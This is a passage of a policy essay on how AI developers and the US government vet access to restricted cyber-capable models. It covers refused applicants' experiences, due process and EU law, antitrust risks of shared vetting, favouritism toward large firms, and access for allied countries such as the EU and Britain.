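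OpenAI's general factors are even harder for applicants to prepare for. *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A bug hunter working alone can't tell how much they must contribute to qualify. However, OpenAI says that buying a contract won't guarantee access to its specialised cyber model, which is a useful safeguard against favouring large customers.

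Both companies offer a clearer route to people whose accounts they have restricted. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes the appeal form for banned users and a button that members of a suspended organisation can use to request a review. It sets no deadline and does not mention applicants refused by the verification programme. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* also links to an appeal form. An applicant who is not suspected of anything may therefore have no way to request the kind of review available to a user suspected of misuse.

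From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic was reviewing its own decisions, so some of the bans it upheld may have been wrong. The figures also exclude applicants to its verification programmes, who are probably more often legitimate than the holders of banned accounts. Still, the company handled far more appeals than a programme for security professionals is likely to receive.

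### Refused applicants

The clearest accounts of refusal come from users of OpenAI's support forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher passed Persona's identity check but failed OpenAI's verification. An OpenAI staff member replies that the company can't override or explain the result, and that the process allows no retries or appeals. Yet the website was telling the researcher to retry. A colleague on the same team had gained access after a few attempts on different devices, so the researcher suspected a bug.

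Another user had held access since April with a work account that could not meet OpenAI's new login rules. On the advice of support staff, the user switched to a personal account, completed Persona's check and was refused, according to the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. A second person in that thread had completed Persona's form but did not claim to have passed. This user asked OpenAI only to check that it had recorded Persona's result correctly, and did not want an appeal or an explanation. Support agents answered several times that they couldn't override results, disclose reasons or offer appeals.

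A South Korean user describes being unable to get any identity document checked in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread started by Alenezi. After more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national identity card, the user found that OpenAI's system now blocked the process before Persona could begin. The user then obtained a passport but could not submit it. Support staff said they could neither override the block nor share the criteria for it.

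Giving a clear reason is not enough if nobody can act on it. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a previously approved user reports being told by email on 7 July that access had ended only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The user later got stuck on a page offering to retry verification. The email had directed the user to support for any error, but support said it had no control over the matter.

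Accounts like these can't show how often OpenAI wrongly refuses people, because applicants who get in rarely post about it. Some of these users may have been ineligible, and a dishonest applicant would complain in much the same words. But OpenAI's replies confirm that its staff follow the no-override rule. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, the company apologised for a technical error that had affected some accounts and repeated in the same message that a denied applicant could not appeal. Under that rule, applicants can't find out whether OpenAI judged them ineligible or refused them because of a technical error.

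In August, OpenAI told all unsuccessful applicants that they could not retry or appeal. By November, it had softened its wording slightly, allowing another attempt when the verification page offered one. Anthropic says applicants who fail its identity check get several attempts and can then use a help form to ask its staff to look into the problem.

### Trusted partners

A company that wants to become a trusted partner has even less guidance, since the executive order describes no way to apply. Yet in September The Information described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after opportunities in corporate America.

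The administration planned to share the framework's details only with companies that were part of the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). White House staff went through it with industry on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). These companies develop models or make chips. A bank or power company that wanted early access to a model had no obvious way to learn the rules.

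A regional power company that never hears from anyone can't tell whether officials rejected it, officials have never heard of it, or a developer left it off the list it proposed. The company can't appeal, because nobody has announced a decision. Published criteria like those the Federation of American Scientists has drafted would help, but the company would also need an address to write to and a right to an answer.

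Discretion without rules also changes how companies behave. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported a complaint that companies would have to "perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut". This gives companies good reason to hire lobbyists and avoid criticising the administration, though neither improves their ability to protect a power grid.

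### What US law requires

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law, but this rule generally does not bind companies. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private decision normally counts as the government's only if officials coerced or strongly encouraged it. If Anthropic's reviewers reject Pruitt's firm on their own, she has no constitutional complaint. An applicant for Specialized Access could argue that the government made the decision if federal officials vetoed the application.

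The dispute over whether the trusted-partner scheme is voluntary therefore affects legal rights. The more freely developers choose their partners, the weaker a rejected company's constitutional claim becomes. Where a developer and the government both helped choose the partners and neither has published an account of the choice, each can say the other was responsible.

A rejected applicant would also have to show that the government had taken away liberty or property. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), hoping for a benefit does not make it one's property. A newcomer who has never used a gated model would probably fail this test. A firm that had built a service around the model before officials cut off its access would have a better but still uncertain argument.

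If an applicant gets that far, courts decide how much procedure is due by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court ruled against him, because he could respond in writing before the payments stopped and could have a full hearing later. It weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
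- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and in harm to its aims

Suppose a federal agency cancels Pruitt's access because it can't find her firm in a state registry. She may lose clients over what could be a misspelled name, which a short exchange of letters would reveal with little effort. An oral hearing would add little, since the dispute is about a document. If the agency instead suspects that a foreign intelligence service controls the firm, a full explanation might expose an informant, and the government's interest in secrecy weighs much more. The test is also a sensible guide for developers, though no court would hold them to it. It suggests that a refused applicant should at least get a written explanation and a chance to reply, with more protection for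 someone who already depends on access.

Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409 makes a lawsuit harder by stating that the order creates no right or benefit, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the United States. Presidents routinely put such a clause in their orders. A company therefore can't sue just because officials ignored the order's terms, for example by choosing partners who do nothing for critical infrastructure. The clause can't cancel rights that come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. But courts usually decline to review a decision if the law gives them no standard to judge it by, and an order without criteria gives them very little to apply.

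Courts have even less room to review export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but such claims are difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. If Anthropic had sued, it would probably have had to prove that the department's view of remote access was more than debatable. Its customers, who lost access without being party to the dispute, would have had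 an even harder case.

The best-known case about secret reasons for exclusion involved the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from aircraft. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen people sued after airlines refused to let them board. They had complained to the government, which would not confirm that they were on the list or explain why they might be. In 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, applied the *Mathews* test and ruled that this procedure was unconstitutional. She accepted that the government had a compelling interest in preventing terrorism, but required it to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give them enough of the reasons to respond, for example through an unclassified summary. Officials could still withhold facts if disclosing them would endanger national security.

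The government then changed its procedure, and in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) an appeals court upheld the new version as applied to four plaintiffs who were still on the No Fly List. The new procedure allows the government to give people only a partial explanation of why they are on the list, and sometimes none.

*Latif* probably gives no legal right to a company refused trusted-partner status. Its plaintiffs could not travel abroad by air and were stigmatised as suspected terrorists, whereas a refused company can still use public models. The case is more useful as evidence that giving reasons is practical. Officials summarised their reasons for people they suspected of terrorism, so they could presumably tell a water company that its security was too weak.

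### The European comparison

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires private hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove a user's content or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms (Article 17; Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain and requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely and non-arbitrary way (Prighter). Platforms can't leave the outcome entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, although that body can't impose a binding settlement.

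These rules would fill most of the gaps in the table for the companies and decisions they cover. But they apply when a company restricts a user because of the user's content, and refusing someone a higher access tier after a failed identity check seems to be a different kind of decision. The Act also covers AI services only partly. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within it. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act on 31 August 2026, the first such decision about an AI chatbot. Articles 17 and 20 are written for hosting services and online platforms, so this classification alone may not help a refused applicant in Paris.

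The applicant might do better under the EU's data protection law. It generally lets people demand human review of a decision that software made alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A security researcher who needs the model for her job could argue that a refusal affects her that seriously, but she might not win.

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Lenders still choose their customers under this rule, so a developer's freedom to refuse people is a poor argument for refusing them without explanation.

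### Whether openness helps impostors

A better argument for secrecy is that impostors can use published criteria and reasons for refusal to work out how to pass. If Anthropic announces that a small testing firm needs two certified testers and a year-old business registration, a criminal group knows what to get. If Anthropic then explains each refusal, the group can fix one fault at a time until it is approved.

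Developers and officials can reduce this danger by publishing the criteria and keeping their detection methods secret. The US tax authority similarly publishes what people may deduct but not the formula it uses to pick returns for audit. Anthropic already tells applicants which certificates it accepts but says much less about how its reviewers spot a forgery.

Publishing a criterion works best when the criterion is hard to meet dishonestly. A rule requiring an offensive security certificate is safe to publish, because an impostor who learns of it still has to pass the exam, or bribe or impersonate someone who has. It isn't safe to publish that reviewers distrust applications sent from a particular type of device, because an impostor can buy another one. A skilled criminal who earns the certificate honestly would gain access whether or not the certificate rule was published.

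Reasons for refusal can be divided in the same way. Telling an applicant that her business registration is less than a year old is safe, because an impostor could learn nothing from it that isn't on the help page, but telling her that her device matches one used by a banned account would help an impostor avoid detection. OpenAI roughly follows this division, since it explains a lapse in a payment plan but not a failed verification. However, it withholds too much. It could tell an applicant that the problem was an unreadable document rather than a suspicion of fraud, and it could check for a recording error without revealing anything.

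Developers can also limit how much an impostor learns from repeated applications. An applicant who gets detailed reasons for each refusal and can reapply every week has many chances to test different answers. Developers might therefore require a longer wait before reapplying when they give a fuller explanation, unless the refusal was their own mistake.

Some refusals will still depend on evidence that the vetter can't disclose. An independent reviewer could read the whole file in confidence, with a security clearance if necessary, and have the power to reverse the decision. The applicant would be at a disadvantage, because she couldn't answer evidence she hadn't seen, and the reviewer might not notice its flaws. Giving her even a vague summary of the evidence would help. If Pruitt has the same name as a banned user, she can easily prove that she is somebody else, but only if someone tells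 her that her name is the problem.

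## Whether vetting favours established firms

A vetter can treat every applicant fairly and still make it harder for small firms to compete. If the required security controls cost any firm $30,000 a year, they cost $30 a person at a company of 1,000 people and $5,000 a person at Joan Pruitt's six-person firm. Established firms could also benefit more directly if large customers get a gated model months before their rivals, or if large developers find the government's rules easier to meet than small developers do, or even help write them. Opening applications to everyone would help a large customer's rivals, but not a small developer that can't read the rules.

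### Customers who got in first

The launch partners of Project Glasswing included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. All three sell security products, and there was no application form for their competitors. Axios reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying is easier for companies that already know people at Anthropic, though Axios did not report which organisations succeeded.

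JPMorgan was the only bank among the named launch partners. Some banks without access asked whether it had received an advantage, according to *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters story reprinted by techpartner.news. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to bank executives that, by June, five of the largest US banks had indicated that they had access. Meanwhile, ICBA (2026), the trade association for community banks, was approaching Glasswing members to get small banks' concerns heard.

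Anthropic argues that protecting widely used software first helps everyone. This is convincing when the companies given access make such software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an older Anthropic model. Everyone who updates the browser benefits, including small banks. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, so their users could benefit even if the maintainers never got access. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 apparently serious flaws by June, and over 90% were real.

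The defence is weaker for JPMorgan, because fixing a flaw in a bank's private code protects only that bank and its customers. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in software that many banks use, the others benefit only when somebody tells them or the software's maker fixes it. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic changed its terms to let partners pass findings to community and regional banks. The change doesn't oblige partners to warn their competitors. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, praised it and urged OpenAI to do the same.

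Since October, individuals have been able to apply for Defense Access and small testing firms for Red Team Access, so Anthropic can also point out that the early lead was temporary. But six months is a long time in a market where the models change every few months, and a security vendor could have used early access to improve its products and sign up customers. The original partners also kept their places in the top tier.

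### Approval as a selling point

Companies that sell security products now advertise that Anthropic has approved them. Cycode, which makes tools for securing code, announced that verified access "strengthens the Cycode platform across the board". When ArmorCode joined the same programme in August, its chief product officer said the access would give customers "an accurate picture of real risk", Lagonsin reported. Competitors still waiting for approval could not make these claims.

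The announcements show that vendors expect approval to help sales, but they are not evidence that it does. They could also mislead buyers into thinking Anthropic had certified the vendors' products, when it had only approved the companies to use its models for certain work. Approval might help a newcomer more than a well-known company, because customers have fewer other reasons to trust the newcomer. An open programme that decides quickly could therefore increase competition, while a slow one protects the companies it approved first.

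Some applicants also compete with Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, so to get approval they must describe their security work to a competitor. Claude Security got access to Mythos 5 before they did. Before that, it had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks while running on a public model, Opus 4.8, according to CyberScoop.

A developer could reduce this conflict by keeping its reviewers separate from its product staff. It could also hold back its own scanner until competitors had a chance to apply, but customers would wait longer for protection. Outside vetting would only partly remove that choice, since the developer would still decide when to offer the model to anyone.

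### Rules that large developers help to write

Government vetting could favour large customers too. Officials who would take the blame for a national blackout will probably think of the biggest power companies first, although the executive order also tells agencies to help small hospitals and banks. However, the stronger evidence of favouritism concerns developers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the government's unpublished framework for covered frontier models. Officials presented the final version in August but did not let those present scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The administration said it was talking to "many more" companies than those three, Axios reported. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally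 excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The organisations argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it.

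A developer that knows the rules can budget for a 30-day government review, build the required access logs and tell its customers when to expect a model. A smaller developer might finish a model before learning that the rules apply to it. Small labs also worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, Nolan reported, even though the government has not said that its review amounts to approval.

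However, companies left out of the framework avoid the review and can release models when they like, which may help them catch up. The framework excludes open models and, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Whether these companies gain or lose overall depends on how much customers value the government's involvement, and the letter offered no evidence that a small lab had lost business.

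The government's reasons for secrecy are hard to assess because it has given so few. Secrecy about the hacking benchmark makes sense, since a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. The executive order doesn't classify the framework, but Axios noted that it doesn't require officials to publish it. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether officials kept it secret for national security or because they did not want outside experts' opinions. The signatories accepted that some portions might have to stay secret. Officials could address most of the signatories' complaint by publishing the definitions, the procedure and the criteria for trusted partners, and withholding the test.

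They had not done so by October, when Democrats were still pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Large developers continued to influence the government's other safety plans. On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for their nonbinding safety accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Officials need to know what is technically possible, so it is reasonable to consult these companies. But a deadline for hiring auditors that suits a company with thousands of employees may not suit one with thirty.

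### Professions that vet their competitors

A professional body does not sell AI models, but its members may compete with the people it vets. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When beauticians and kiosk owners began whitening teeth for less, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board then sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many recipients left the market.

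The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, brought a case against the board. The board argued that it was immune because it was part of the state. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to change them, and not be a competitor.

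A private body like CREST would not have a state's immunity, so the ruling is more useful as a guide to designing a credentialing body. Suppose established security firms controlled the body and it rejected Pruitt's firm, which charges less than they do. The rejection might be correct, but nobody should have to rely on her competitors' judgment. Experienced testers could judge her technical skill, and people outside the industry could set the criteria and hear her appeal.

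Research on occupational licensing gives some idea of the possible effects of vetting. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15% and reduces employment by about 29%. Customers pay higher prices but value the service more, which makes up for roughly 80% of the increase. Even so, Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing in these occupations did more harm than good on average.

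Kleiner and three colleagues (2016) looked at prices more directly by studying state rules that stop nurse practitioners from doing some work without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by between 3% and 16%, and the researchers found no sign that the rules lowered infant mortality.

These figures don't apply directly to AI. A licence is a legal condition of doing the work, whereas Pruitt can test a hospital's systems without a credential. But if hospitals come to expect tests that use the strongest models, the credential will become something close to a licence. The benefits differ too. Kleiner and Soltas measured what customers would pay for a better service, while the main reason to vet users of an exploit-writing model is to protect people who aren't customers. That could justify a higher cost if the vetting stops attackers.

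### Whether developers may share decisions

A shared credential would spare Pruitt from applying to each developer separately, but it would require competing developers to cooperate. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

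The main danger for shared vetting is that it could become a group boycott, in which companies agree not to deal with someone. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a shop. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, but indicated that it might if the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete. A few developers that control the only models able to write advanced exploits might fit that description. They would be at most risk if they sold security tools and excluded a rival.

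An older case, *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), is more encouraging. Cement companies had told one another about their customers' building projects because some contractors were lying to get more cement than their contracts allowed. The Court found nothing illegal in sharing information to prevent fraud, since the companies had not agreed on how to treat the customers. By the same reasoning, developers would be safer sharing reports of confirmed misuse and deciding separately how to respond than agreeing to refuse everyone on a list.

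A credential raises similar questions. It seems fairly safe for each developer to decide on its own to accept CREST's credential while leaving other routes open. An agreement among developers to accept nothing else would be riskier, especially if they had helped write the criteria.

Most of the legal debate in 2026 was about whether developers could agree to slow down, not whether they could share vetting. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition specialists about coordinated rollouts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organisation might work under existing law, while another warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued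 that developers already had more room to cooperate than the debate suggested.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of developers that wanted both safety rules and exemptions from competition law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Both were responding to the companies' request to limit development together. A shared register of people caught misusing models is much narrower, and officials might view it more favourably.

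Developers have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months. That is too slow for an urgent warning that someone has stolen an approved account, but it need not stop developers from planning a credential.

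Congress could protect some of this sharing. A 2015 law already exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats, and Felstead suggests a similar exemption for AI risks. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to a press release on Capitol Releases, it would let AI companies share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith against defined national security risks. A report that a user had attacked a power station would have a good chance of qualifying, but a list of applicants with weak paperwork probably would not. A related proposal filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would not protect boycotts and would require a company to prove that it had acted in good faith.

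Even a lawful scheme could favour large developers if they ran it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members already share information about threats, includes no startups or smaller companies, according to Just Security. Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of how this sharing works are public. If the Forum issued the credential or kept the register, small developers would have to vet users alone or depend on a system their largest competitors controlled. Letting any developer join on equal terms would help, as long as the fee was low and the newcomer could protect the data.

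### Data that would reveal favouritism

Comparing approval rates for large and small firms would be a first step, but the comparison could mislead. In the invented example below, the vetter approves 90% of accredited firms and 30% of unaccredited ones, regardless of size.

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited applicants | 180 | 200 |
| Accredited applicants approved | 162 | 180 |
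| Other applicants | 20 | 800 |
| Other applicants approved | 6 | 240 |
| Overall approval rate | 84% | 42% |

Large firms' applications succeed twice as often as small firms' only because more large firms are accredited. A fair comparison would therefore be between large and small firms that have similar evidence and apply for the same tier. If small firms still did worse, the reviewers would need to explain why. If the gap disappeared, the remaining question would be whether accreditation predicts safe use well enough to justify its cost to a small firm.

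To test whether a developer favours its best customers, outsiders would also need approval rates broken down by how much applicants spend with the developer and whether they sell a competing product. An auditor could calculate these from confidential records and publish only the rates. With the developer's consent, the auditor could also submit pairs of invented applications that differed only in the size of the firm, without telling the developer's reviewers which applications were fake.

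Waiting times matter as well, because a firm gains little from approval that arrives after its client has hired somebody else. A developer should publish the median and 90th-percentile waits by firm size and tier. It should measure them from the first submission, since a small firm may spend weeks answering requests for more documents. The figures should also include pending applications, because otherwise a vetter could appear fast by deciding the easy cases and leaving the hard ones in a queue.

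The government would first have to disclose who its trusted partners are. A list of each partner's sector, size and date of admission would show whether small utilities and community banks were being admitted. If naming a partner would make it a target for attack, officials could withhold the name and publish the rest of the entry. They would also need to record who asked for access and didn't get it, which is difficult while there is no way to apply.

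## Access for allied countries

An American firm that a vetter treats badly can complain to its member of Congress. A hospital in Munich that needs the same model has no representative to complain to, since nearly all the people deciding on its access are American. The hospital may also get a different answer depending on whether the developer or the US government decides. A developer mainly considers whether a foreign applicant's systems matter and whether the applicant can keep the model safe, while the government also has to consider rival states, trade talks and its own networks.

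### Whom Anthropic trusted

The organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in June 2026 were based in more than 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times source who described these countries as friendly to the United States and named 14 of them. Most of the 14 are US treaty allies, such as Germany, Japan and Canada, but India and Switzerland have no defence treaty with the United States. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America.

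The US government and others had some part in Anthropic's choice, as they worked with the company for several weeks before the expansion. Anthropic also negotiated with the European Union for weeks and offered it access to Mythos in early June, according to Chatham House.

### Who lost access in June

The directive of 12 June replaced Anthropic's judgement with a test of nationality, which treated a French hospital and a Russian intelligence officer alike. Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality to comply, as ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains, so Americans lost access to both models too.

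Cisco and Dragos, a US firm that protects industrial systems, told Bloomberg that they still had access to an older model, Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing, but Anthropic then told the agency it would not get access.

| Who | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
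|---|---|---|---|
| The public, in any country | No Fable 5 | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| US organisations | No Mythos 5, though at least two kept Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 for an approved list | Mythos 5 for an approved list, with talks about adding more |
| Foreign employees of approved US organisations | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Partners outside the US | No Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5 | Talks about access |
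| ENISA | Invitation withdrawn | No access | EU still in talks |

The Next Web argues that the export rule, not merit, explains who kept access. That may be right, but two American firms and one European agency are a small sample. The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. So either Anthropic had been planning to give ENISA Mythos 5, or it went further than the directive required. Anthropic did not explain how it was deciding.

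The partial release of 26 June changed the test for access again, this time to the user's employer. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, more than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5. All were American organisations, but their foreign employees could also use the model. An American engineer working at a hospital in Munich would still have had no access.

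OpenAI made a different decision and gave the EU access to a model. In mid-June it was arranging access to its advanced model for ENISA and NATO, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson said the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber and hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). If one developer can't serve an ally, another may still be able to, unless the developers' government restricts both.

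### The G7 talks

Three days after the directive, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, country representatives discussed wider access to American models with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story, reports that selected "trusted partners" would be able to use the models despite the restrictions. The executive order of 2 June had used the same term for organisations that get early access, but at the G7 it could refer to a country.

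Accounts of the outcome differ. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a summit compromise, under which the United States would admit states or companies that accepted its conditions. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* calls the talks exploratory and says "nothing has been agreed". On the last day of the summit, a Reuters story reprinted by techpartner.news as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) still described the scheme as under discussion. In their joint statement, the leaders told officials and experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

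Attendees gave different impressions of what was discussed. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said the lunch with AI executives had not addressed the suspension "head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Both accounts could be true if Macron made his plea elsewhere.

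The most careful account, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), quotes the leaders' agreement to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. It mentions the trusted-partner programme only as a reported initiative, so the leaders probably discussed the scheme without adopting it. Macron expected progress within weeks, and the G7 planned a September meeting of ministers to work on standards, but no public agreement on access appears to have followed.

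### The NATO summit

The argument continued before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Axios noted that the United States had lifted its controls by then, but that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the sudden changes frustrated allies. The NSA and CISA had been testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage, while only a few other countries, including Britain, had at first been allowed to evaluate it.

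Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. She argued that if allies moved first, they could have every capability their adversaries had. This matters particularly to an alliance because its members share military information and an intruder can look for the member with the weakest defences. Yet Stanciuc, writing two days before the summit, expected the dispute to barely come up in its official business.

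### Britain's testers

The next dispute was over access to models for testing rather than for defence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release to find out what they can do and how people might misuse them. Sandle reported for Reuters that it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In August the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had early access to almost every frontier model.

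In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had applied it loosely, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes both AISI and the US government testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch.

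Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at first and said it was working with the government to add foreign partners.

The White House reversed its request in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays a Telegraph report that Narayan had privately lobbied for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. They warn that the institute can't take its access for granted, because it has no legal power to make companies share models. Parliament could give it that power, but a British law would be hard to enforce against a company that keeps its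 unreleased models in the United States and has orders from Washington.

In mid-November, AISI had its early access back and the June export restrictions were gone, but the US government could still interrupt access again. It is unclear whether ENISA ever received Mythos. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to public-sector security teams on 30 November, it included only American ones. The US government still helps review newcomers to Specialized Access, including foreign ones.

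### The American case

Lutnick's letter in June showed that US officials worry about rivals such as China and Russia getting hold of the models. Every organisation with access is another place where someone can steal an account, and the US government can't easily inspect or prosecute a careless agency abroad.

But there is little public evidence that allies are more careless than Americans. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April included a worker at one of Anthropic's own contractors. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, a rival could still steal models directly from the companies even if allies were excluded.

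The US government also claims the right to use American companies' models first. The official who defended the September request justified it by saying "because they're American companies". A government does owe its own citizens protection first, and a model that can break into US systems is a good reason to patch those systems quickly. This supports a short delay better than a ban. The argument is also weaker for withholding a model from AISI than from ordinary users, because AISI's testers may find faults in the model's safeguards that US testers missed, and Americans benefit when the developer fixes them.

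Control over access also gives the United States bargaining power. President Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and criticised Europe's economic choices. Axios sees the restrictions as part of a transactional approach in which allies must help America win the AI race. Trump didn't offer access in return for concessions in those remarks, but European officials seem to expect such demands. The Commission's spokesperson said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

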